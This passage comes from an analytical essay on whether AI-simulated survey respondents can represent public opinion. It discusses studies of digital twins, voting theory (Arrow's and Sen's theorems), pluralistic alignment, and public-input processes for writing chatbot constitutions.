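The evidence for the first two of these is weaker than it looks. When records contain little information about an answer, the best guess for each person is close to the average, so even an ideal forecaster's answers would vary less than people's. They would also resemble a demographic forecast more than they resemble the real answers, because much of the variation in real answers is unpredictable. The evidence on education, opinions and knowledge doesn't have this problem.

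To check how much the records could reveal, Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on them, together with other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning evidently do little to predict a person's view of, for example, hiring algorithms, whichever model uses them. Without any answers to the question, the twins matched the correlation that the statistical model achieved with answers from about 180 people, and the accuracy it achieved with about 75.

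The gap between these results and the interview study's probably depends a lot on how closely the records related to the questions. Park and colleagues tested twins on social attitudes after asking about social issues, and many of their prompts held answers from the same survey. A better model may also have helped, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not beat Peng and colleagues' best GPT-4.1 result, a correlation of 0.232. When Park and colleagues repeated the test for individuality on their own data, twins with full records matched the real person on 73% of answers and a generic simulated respondent on 64%. Twins given only demographics matched the real person on 61% and the generic respondent on 75%. So a twin can be more than a stereotype if its records are relevant to the question.

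### Twins in place of a poll

Pollsters care more about estimating public opinion accurately than about matching individuals. Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, compared digital twins' answers with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both problems, over-determination and flattening, can therefore persist when models are given detailed records of real people instead of demographic descriptions.

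Other studies have also found Republican views harder for AI to represent than Democratic ones, according to Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's survey methods, in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling. Richer records may narrow such gaps. In the interview study, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with full records, which was also the size of the difference in people's own consistency. Pew has some stake in whether models can stand in for people, because its business is interviewing them, and Simile's founders have a stake on the other side.

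### Training on survey results

Twins require records of individuals, but a model can also learn from published results for groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners or college graduates. For each group and question, training minimized

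Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the share of the group that chose an option, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the options. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose, which discourages it from putting everything on one option. Each group supplied the same number of examples, so its influence did not depend on how much its members write online.

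The table shows the Wasserstein distance between real answers and those of Llama 3 70B, the largest of the four models. Lower is better.

| Source of answers | Pew polls left out of training | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

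Training cut the error by 32% on the Pew polls and 40% on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. Error also fell for groups missing from the training data. The smaller Llama 2 7B was not trained on results by age, yet its error for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115. Even so, the best trained model's error was still about three times what sampling alone would produce. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions, would bring the error of one of the smaller models down to 0.07.

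All of these surveys are American, and the researchers leave open whether the method works for groups defined by several traits, such as elderly Korean American women, or for opinions that change over time. They could not settle the question about changing opinions with their tests, because some of the held-out polls were older than any poll in the training data.

Other work suggests that training helps less as questions become less familiar. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that a model Kim and Lee trained on the General Social Survey filled in missing answers well but was less accurate on questions that had never been in the survey. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on European surveys. On new questions from the same families of surveys, 4.5% of its answers would have had to change to match the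 real ones, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions from outside those families, its error was 4.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, given only a few examples in its prompt, had an error of 3.3%.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Suppose a pollster has twins of 10,000 people, and 70% of the twins say that the patient should decide about life support. The pollster then asks 100 of the real people, chosen at random. Of these, 55% say the patient should decide, while 68% of their twins said so. The correction is

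corrected share = share among all twins + (share among people asked − share among their twins),

or 70 + (55 − 68) = 57%. If the model overstates support for the patient, the subtraction removes that bias on average, however large it is. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, cite several proposals for combining simulated and human data that likewise keep human answers as the basis for estimates.

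The correction makes an estimate trustworthy, but it does not make it much more precise unless the twins are good. With a very large number of twins, and the best possible weight on their answers, n real respondents are worth

n / (1 − r²)

respondents, where r is the correlation between people and their twins. At a correlation of 0.6, 100 people are worth 156. At 0.2, about the average that Peng and colleagues found, they are worth 104, so the pollster could do as well by interviewing four more people. A correction for a small group also needs enough real members of that group, and a random sample of 100 Americans would contain very few Korean Americans.

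Pollsters can instead adjust simulated answers to match published survey tables, but this leaves some errors uncorrected. Using three American surveys, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. After they matched the overall simulated results to the human ones on one of the surveys, the correlations were still 1.5 times too strong for one model and 2.4 times for another. Matching the answers within each party necessarily removed the excess gap between parties, but the errors in the correlations between opinions remained larger than the differences between two human samples.

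Their own method randomly assigns each simulated person a stable level of political interest, a set of priorities and some departures from the party line before matching the tables. This brought correlations between unrelated issues close to human levels in their main test. The method still needs tables of real answers to the same questions.

Once those answers exist, a language model may be unnecessary. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 47 language models with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that records how often people give each answer and how their answers correlate, then generates artificial respondents with the same patterns. The data were 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work. The copula scored 0.824 on a combined measure with a maximum of 1, and the best language model scored 0.813. The comparison slightly favors the copula, because the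 163 people used to fit it were among the 263 used to score it. The language models also had only eleven facts about each person, and results from a workplace survey may not apply to public opinion.

Park and colleagues found a similar tie on social attitudes. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same question matched 72.6% of responses, and the best twins matched 72.8%. The twins were given no one's answers to that question, which is their main advantage over the statistical methods.

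### Questions nobody has asked

That advantage matters most for new questions, where the evidence is mixed. Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people, has repeatedly tested simulated respondents. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample does not correct a bias that its members share. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the same weakness in the firm's first tests, along with errors of more than 10 points for subgroups even on Trump's approval.

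Bafna and colleagues got more encouraging results from a cleaner test. They built twins of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents from a 2025 survey, using 258 answers from each, and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered, so the model could not have memorized the results. The twins ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. The twins' averages were typically off by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

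Some errors were much larger. The twins predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but the real figure was 37.5%. Their answers also varied too little, and they failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals. That last failure is partly excusable because the two groups differed so little on these everyday local matters that even two halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on which questions divided them. Bafna and colleagues recommend using twins to choose survey questions and then putting those questions to real people.

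A model's general knowledge can therefore provide a rough average for a new question, but the repairs help most when people have already answered a similar one. The repairs also carry over gaps in who was asked. Only 2.3% of the participants in the interview study had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and the Pew surveys used for training exclude people in nursing homes. A pollster who wants to know what nursing home residents think about a son overriding his mother would have few records to build twins from and no survey table to correct them with, so the pollster would have to ask the residents first.

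## Whether accurate prediction would count as representation

Suppose a model made polling unnecessary by predicting, without error, what every nursing home resident would say about a son overriding his mother. A health ministry uses the predictions to write its rules on life support, and no resident hears about this until the rules are in force. Many people would hesitate to say that the ministry had represented the residents, even though it had their opinions exactly right.

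### Resembling people, acting for them and answering to them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguishes several meanings of the word. A representative can resemble the people she represents, as a good sample resembles a population (descriptive representation). She can act for them (substantive representation). She can also have formal standing because people authorized her in advance or can hold her to account afterward. Pitkin also discusses symbols, such as a flag or a monarch, which represent a people only as long as the people accept them.

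The ministry's model resembles the residents more closely than any parliament could, at least in its opinions. Pitkin objects that resemblance concerns what a representative is like and leaves out what the representative does. If 60% of residents want the patient to decide and 40% want the family to, the model is equally accurate whether the ministry sides with the 60%, sides with the 40% or ignores the figures.

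For Pitkin, acting for people means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. The people represented must be capable of judgment themselves, so looking after an infant doesn't qualify. A representative may sometimes go against their wishes, but then owes them an explanation. A model could do part of this by following a resident's wishes in detail and pointing out when a proposed rule would harm her.

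It is less clear that an accurate model's explanations would be useful. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models with the decision policies of different organizations. In one field, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision-making followed the organization's values. A model could likewise predict a resident's answers to familiar questions while weighing considerations she would reject, and she would find out only when a new kind of case came up.

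Formal standing comes from authorization, not accuracy. A resident can appoint a model to speak for her, and a legislature can tell a ministry to consult one, but either could also authorize an inaccurate one. Accountability is even harder to establish, because voters can punish a politician who wants to stay in office, while a model presumably loses nothing of that kind when someone replaces it. The minister who relied on the model or the company that built it has to answer instead.

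Power can be legitimate without resemblance or election. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, whom people often obey without having chosen them. But judges give reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and legislatures can change the laws they apply. The ministry's residents would need similar safeguards.

### When a prediction might be enough

The case for prediction is strongest when nobody can ask the person. Suppose the mother is unconscious. In many countries her doctors would ask a relative what she would have wanted, which is a request for a prediction. Relatives are not especially good at it. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. If a model were right 95% of the time, it would be hard to justify preferring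 the son's guess on the ground that it respects his mother's wishes. (There could be other grounds. Some patients want their family to decide, even if the family gets it wrong.)

Real participation also leaves people out, some groups more than others. The US Census Bureau found that 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, hear from very few people. A perfect model would count everyone once, including people who work nights, cannot read the ballot or live in institutions that pollsters skip. A defender of prediction can fairly say that the usual alternative is a decision based on whoever took part, which does not amount to everyone's consent.

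Prediction is also faster and cheaper than a real vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that would hold a simulated vote on every request. It would write many candidate replies, predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, apply a voting rule and send the winner. Real people could not vote on the son's letter while he waits. The realistic alternative is a default answer shaped by a few raters who never saw his request, so even a mediocre simulation of the public might be an improvement.

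### What the residents would still lack

Predicting residents' answers accurately does not give the ministry their consent. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient will agree to an operation still has to ask her, because her agreement gives permission that she has the right to refuse. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue that the legitimacy of principles for AI depends on first recognizing people's right to speak about those principles and influence them. A ministry that predicts what residents would say, however accurately, but never lets them say it does not meet this condition.

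A resident who is asked can also change her mind. She may talk to her daughter, learn what a ventilator does, or notice that her first answer was really about money. A perfect model could perhaps predict that too, but someone would have to choose whether it should predict her answer today, after a week's thought, or after a conversation with a particular relative. In some cases there may be nothing to predict yet, because she will form a view only when someone asks her.

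Officials could also choose the simulation that gives the result they want. Suppose 48% of residents support a rule, and an official can pick from ten defensible combinations of model, wording and population. If each combination has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance that at least one shows a majority in favor is about 98%. In practice the errors would be correlated, which lowers that chance. Officials can also pick selectively among human polls, but each poll is expensive and takes weeks, while a simulation can be rerun within hours and the unwelcome result deleted.

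A ministry could limit this by publishing its choice of model, question wording and population before running anything. If predictions were perfectly accurate, the official could no longer choose among predictions with different errors, but would still decide what to ask and whom to count.

Prediction seems good enough when the person cannot be asked, or when it only informs people who are accountable for the decision. It is a poor substitute for asking when the person is available and the decision binds her. Most proposals for chatbots fall between these cases, because nobody can consult the public about every reply, but a company can consult people about the rules that govern the replies.

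### Three consistent people and an inconsistent majority

Knowing everyone's opinions also doesn't settle how to combine them. Suppose three people rank the three earlier answers to the son: A (defend his mother's refusal), M (arrange a meeting) and B (help him overrule her).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | M | B |
| Ben | M | B | A |
| Chloe | B | A | M |

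Each ranking makes sense on its own. Chloe, for instance, prefers a clear answer either way because she thinks a meeting would only prolong things. But two of the three people prefer A to M, two prefer M to B, and two prefer B to A, so whichever answer the model gives, a majority would have preferred another. Better prediction would not solve this, because we already know all three rankings exactly.

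The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. His theorem concerns a finite group of at least two people and at least three options. Each person ranks all the options, with ties allowed. A rule must turn every possible combination of these rankings into one collective ranking, which has to compare every pair of options and be transitive (if it puts X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it puts X at least as high as Z). No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

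- Unanimity: if everyone ranks X strictly above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the collective ranking orders X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting on each pair meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle, as it did here, so it doesn't always yield a ranking. The Borda count, which standard reward training follows under ideal conditions, always yields a ranking but violates independence. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax independence, because the alternatives lead to dictators, oligarchies or people with vetoes.

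Many voting rules remain if the independence condition is dropped, and they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: four rank the options X, Y, Z; four X, Z, Y; nine Y, Z, X; four Z, X, Y; and two Z, Y, X.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20 |
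| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | X, by 12 to 11 over Y |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | Y |

Someone therefore has to choose the rule, and with these ballots that choice alone decides the winner. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a sensible conclusion from this, which is that developers should disclose the voting rule built into their training. (Mishra's own example is also a cycle. The answer that majority rule supposedly selects there loses to one of the others by 55% to 45%.)

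### What the theorem does not rule out

Mishra also makes a much stronger claim, that human feedback cannot align a model with everyone. This claim rests on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over a private choice of their own.

Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each controls his own reading, the libertine reads the book and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

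The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. A developer can avoid it by letting each user settle private matters and disregarding other people's preferences about them, even unanimous ones. So Sen's theorem shows that some reasonable-sounding principles conflict for some combinations of preferences. It doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that any model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The developer's solution doesn't cover the son's letter, which is not a private matter because his mother bears the consequences.

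Arrow's theorem is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. It doesn't imply that cycles are common. If everyone saw the meeting as a halfway point between the other two answers, and preferred answers closer to their own position, nobody would rank the answers as Chloe does and no cycle could occur. The theorem also assumes that people only rank options. If we knew how strongly each person felt, and could compare those strengths between people, we could average them. Ordinary training comparisons lack that information, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes results in which two comparisons from each person, instead of one, reveal the mix of preferences in a population, given certain assumptions about its structure.

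A model doesn't have to produce a single collective ranking either, since it can choose among answers at random. Halpern and colleagues discuss "maximal lotteries", which set the chances so that no other answer, or mix of answers, would on average win a majority vote against the lottery. If one answer beats each of the others, it is always chosen. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, each answer has a one-in-three chance. This treats the three of them fairly, but it would be an odd way to advise the son, because he could keep asking until he got his letter.

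Developers can also build several models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends splitting up when they can't agree on a restaurant. They point out that this can divide people needlessly and doesn't work for a government that needs one system for everybody. It wouldn't work inside a family either, if the son's chatbot wrote to the hospital in favor of treatment and his mother's wrote against it.

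Some of the harder problems are specific to language models. A ballot lists a few candidates, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that the options in training are different settings of a model's many internal numbers, which makes the classical results difficult to apply. A model can also word the same answer to a single request in countless ways. In the earlier example with 100 raters, M won the Borda count although 55 raters preferred A. If the developers had included nine rewordings of A, and raters were indifferent among them, A would have won, with 51% against 50.5%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone must first decide how similar two answers have to be to count as copies.

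None of this is a reason to prefer human institutions to models, because parliaments and referendums are also subject to Arrow's theorem. But a parliament's voting rule is public and its members can change it, while a reward model's rule is a side effect of a training formula that few users have heard of.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Perhaps a model that serves many people shouldn't pick one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, and names one after the Overton window, the range of policies that a public considers acceptable.

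| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What the son would get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | An account of the case for his mother's decision, for the family's, and for a meeting |
| Steerable | Faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies | A reply from within, say, a Confucian view of family duty, if he asks for one |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | One answer, drawn with the same odds as picking a member of the public |

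The last suits a model that stands in for survey respondents. It is a poor way to give advice, for the same reason as the lottery. Sorensen and colleagues add that it would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that it isn't obvious whose opinions a general chatbot should match.

Showing the range of reasonable views suits advice better, but this approach depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. That definition could include a popular prejudice and exclude a small religious minority's view of dying. They allow for extra restrictions, for example on safety, and acknowledge the risk of false balance. To address this risk, they suggest stating how much support each answer has, which again requires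 an accurate estimate of opinion.

A steerable model leaves the choice of perspective to whoever is typing. Here that is the son, and his mother isn't in the conversation. Someone must also decide which perspectives to allow, and a model told to adopt a group's perspective may produce the kind of stereotype described in earlier sections.

These aims need different evidence. When a model lists five views, evidence is still needed that people hold them. When it changes its answer after being told to speak as a Korean American, the test is whether Korean Americans would recognize the answer as one they might give. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a pluralistic aim and a real group of people to judge it by. Some pursued more than one aim or used more than one kind of group, so counting each combination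 of aim and group separately gives 18 attempts to match distributions, 16 to steer models and only 4 to show the range of views.

All four judged the range against a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. This gap is unfortunate because a list of views that satisfies Americans in general may still present elderly Korean Americans as if they all agreed. Developers can already train models to present a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains one small model to do this by itself, whereas an earlier system combined a main model with others trained on particular communities.

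### Matching opinion and respecting rights

A model arguably shouldn't match some opinions. The World Values Survey asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand, 91% answered "never". In Tajikistan, 23% did, and most people chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model that simulates Tajik respondents ought to reproduce this spread of answers, but a chatbot that advises Tajik women ought not to.

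Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tried to measure this tension. They had five models answer the survey's questions and scored how strongly each model's answers leaned toward those of WEIRD countries, with a separate score for each of the label's five traits. Three models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the majority verdict was used. In a sample of 150 answers, this verdict matched that of human reviewers for 91%.

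Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. BLOOM, for example, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. However, the full results support a weaker conclusion.

| Model | Match with Western countries (higher is more WEIRD) | Answers judged to violate the Universal Declaration |
|---|---|---|
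| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% |

The gap of 2 to 4 points appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues call the most WEIRD of the five, did about as badly as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of violations, 16.7%, when judged by the Southeast Asian human rights declaration. GPT-4's post-training may simply have done the most to discourage offensive answers.

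The grading is also open to doubt, because GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM served as judges as well as subjects. Some of the answers counted as violations were factual claims. When GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But the question asked how often this happens, and in some countries "fairly often" is true. With five models and gaps this small, the study doesn't establish that making a model less WEIRD makes it worse on human rights.

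Whatever the exact numbers, if a public's opinions include support for beating wives, a model cannot both match them and respect women's rights. A natural response is to use rights as a limit on what models may say, but a critic can reply that rights also reflect the values of the people who wrote them. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, 48 of its 58 members voted in favor and 8 abstained, while much of Africa was still under colonial rule. A year earlier, the board of the American Anthropological Association had warned the drafters against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America.

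This objection has some force, but less than it first seems to. The drafters included people from China, Lebanon and India, and later charters from Africa, the Arab world and Southeast Asia share many of the same principles. Governments wrote those charters, though, and the people whose rights are most at risk often had little say in them. That is a reason to include more people in setting the standard, not to replace it with a survey in which the Tajik women who object to being beaten would be outvoted.

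### Preferences, values and fair procedures

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives several reasons not to use preferences as the target for AI alignment. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. And people adapt their preferences to what they can get. A mother who has deferred to her son for forty years may honestly say that he should decide, and a perfect prediction of her answer would reproduce the effects of that deference.

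Gabriel argues that correcting preferences for ignorance and poor reasoning helps only a little, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Aiming for people's interests works better, but doesn't settle whose interests should take priority when they conflict. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles. Because people reasonably disagree about morality, he says the task is to find a fair way to choose principles without first discovering the true ones. He considers three procedures for making this choice.

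One approach is to look for principles that people with different worldviews already accept for their own reasons, such as basic human rights. These principles are more useful for ruling out answers than for choosing between acceptable ones. They would forbid a chatbot to help the son forge his mother's signature, but they may not settle whether it should help him write a persuasive letter. People may also agree less than they appear to. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that shared words like "fairness" but defined them differently. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

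Another procedure, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to work out what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. People who might turn out to be either the mother or the son would have a reason to protect both. Gabriel suggests that people choosing this way would probably want safe systems, might want to keep human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst off. The last procedure is to combine people's actual views, by adding them up or through voting and discussion. Adding them up has the problems with cycles and preferences described above.

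In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more radical proposal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He suggested that it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. This proposal answers Gabriel's worry about ignorance, and it would let a model disregard opinions that people would abandon on reflection.

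Predicting what people would want on reflection also removes the only check we have, which is to compare a predicted opinion with a survey. Nobody can survey the people we would have become. If the model predicts that the residents would, on reflection, want their sons to decide, the residents' objections can't refute it, because they haven't done the reflecting. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar concern about a much smaller adjustment, "correcting" people's feedback for psychological biases. Developers who do this may discard real information, or use the correction as an excuse to remove feedback they find inconvenient.

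Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and the results vary with the context and the question. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, and some of the same people might say that, all things considered, companies shouldn't offer one. Both answers are accurate reports, so predicting them perfectly would not settle which one a model should act on. Preferences also change, sometimes because a person's values change rather than because the person has learned something. There may then be no neutral way to say whether the earlier or later self should count.

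Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a model should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A general chatbot would aim to be a good assistant, one that respects people other than the user and doesn't pretend to know which choice is best when the choice is hard. They argue that much existing training already works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than saying what they personally want.

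For the son's letter, this is more useful than a poll. A good assistant might help him put his worries to the doctors while making clear that his mother has refused treatment. But people disagree about what a good assistant owes a son, partly because they disagree about what a son owes his mother. A family that expects children to make such decisions could see the reminder of her refusal as a lecture from a foreigner. People would then be disagreeing about standards instead of answers, and Arrow's theorem applies to votes on either. But there are far fewer standards than answers, so asking people about them is at least practical.

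## Surveys and votes that feed public input into AI models

Several companies and research groups have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. They recruit people, collect their statements, votes or ratings, and turn this input into rules or training data. They then train a model or revise a document, and test the result. The organizers have to use their own judgment at every step. In most of the exercises below, people answer alone. The next section covers exercises where they discuss the question first.

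| Step | What the organizers decide |
|---|---|
| Recruit people | Which public counts, and whom to screen out |
| Collect input | Which questions and examples people see, and whether they vote, rank or rate |
| Turn input into rules or data | What to drop, merge or reword, and how to count votes |
| Train a model or revise a document | Which changes to accept, and how they rank against existing rules |
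| Test | What to measure, and what to compare it with |

The form of the ballot can change the outcome. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the example of secret voting, which protects people from pressure, and public voting, which makes them answerable for their choices. The same people may vote differently under each, and it isn't obvious which result reflects what they really want.

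### A constitution by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that promotes public input into AI, asked Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because the recruitment company's tools didn't track it. After a pilot produced poor data, they also excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so this filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

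Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They can also add statements, but they can't reply to one another. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so.

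Polis software then sorts people by how they vote. It treats each person's votes as a list of numbers and reduces these lists to positions on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together. A second procedure divides the map into clusters. In this case there were two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which for two groups is

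score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees.

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. The table shows how three imaginary statements would score if the larger group made up 65% of voters.

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All voters agree | Score | Included |
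|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
| 30% | 90% | 51% | 0.27 | No |

Caputo calls the process majoritarian and objects that it left out minority views. Statements needed support from both groups. Even if one group agreed unanimously, at least 72% of the other had to agree. A statement with 83% support could therefore fail, so the process wasn't majoritarian in the ordinary sense. But Caputo is right that a view held mainly by the smaller group could not be included.

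Even this protection covers only minorities large enough to form their own cluster. A sample of 1,002 Americans would include perhaps half a dozen Korean Americans. If they all voted against a statement that everyone else supported, the statement's score would hardly change.

Other methods of counting votes would give minorities more influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says the process offers no formal guarantees and suggests choosing a constitution through an election with many winners, in which the candidates are values. Some rules for such elections guarantee that a third of the voters, if they agree, can choose about a third of the values, but the resulting constitution might contradict itself. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes labeling disputed provisions and printing a minority wording beside the main one, with equal standing. The same body would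 draft both, because separate drafters would tend to write the minority text less well. Someone would still have to decide what the model does when the two wordings conflict, though in high-stakes cases the model could leave the decision to a human.

### What changed in the model

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare two answers against a written principle, then uses its choices in place of human comparisons. The researchers therefore merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

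Huang and colleagues estimate that the resulting Public constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly 50% in their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It was also worded more positively, with over half of its principles describing what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Some of the agreement may come from vagueness. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists statements that the process treated as shared values, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". People who disagree about whether the chatbot should write the son's letter can all vote for doing the right thing. Huang and colleagues also chose each principle independently of the others, so when two principles conflict, the model has to choose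 between them.

The researchers trained two models that were identical except for the constitution, which was based on public input for one (the Public model) and written by Anthropic for the other. The two did equally well on language and mathematics. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Raters found the two about equally helpful and Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

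The Public model's answers to opinion questions were further from those of Americans of every political leaning, by 2 to 3 points on the similarity score. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to give opinions more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. A model can therefore behave more as people want while its answers resemble theirs less. The kind of audit described earlier would have scored this change as a decline.

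None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that it did. The paper found that models trained this way followed principles about what to avoid fairly well but struggled with positive principles, which make up most of the public's constitution. This is only weak evidence, because the models in the paper were trained on a different constitution.

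### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

Unlike Anthropic, which asked people for principles, OpenAI asked them to judge answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant received 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI's researchers chose the requests, and participants did not review the Model Spec.

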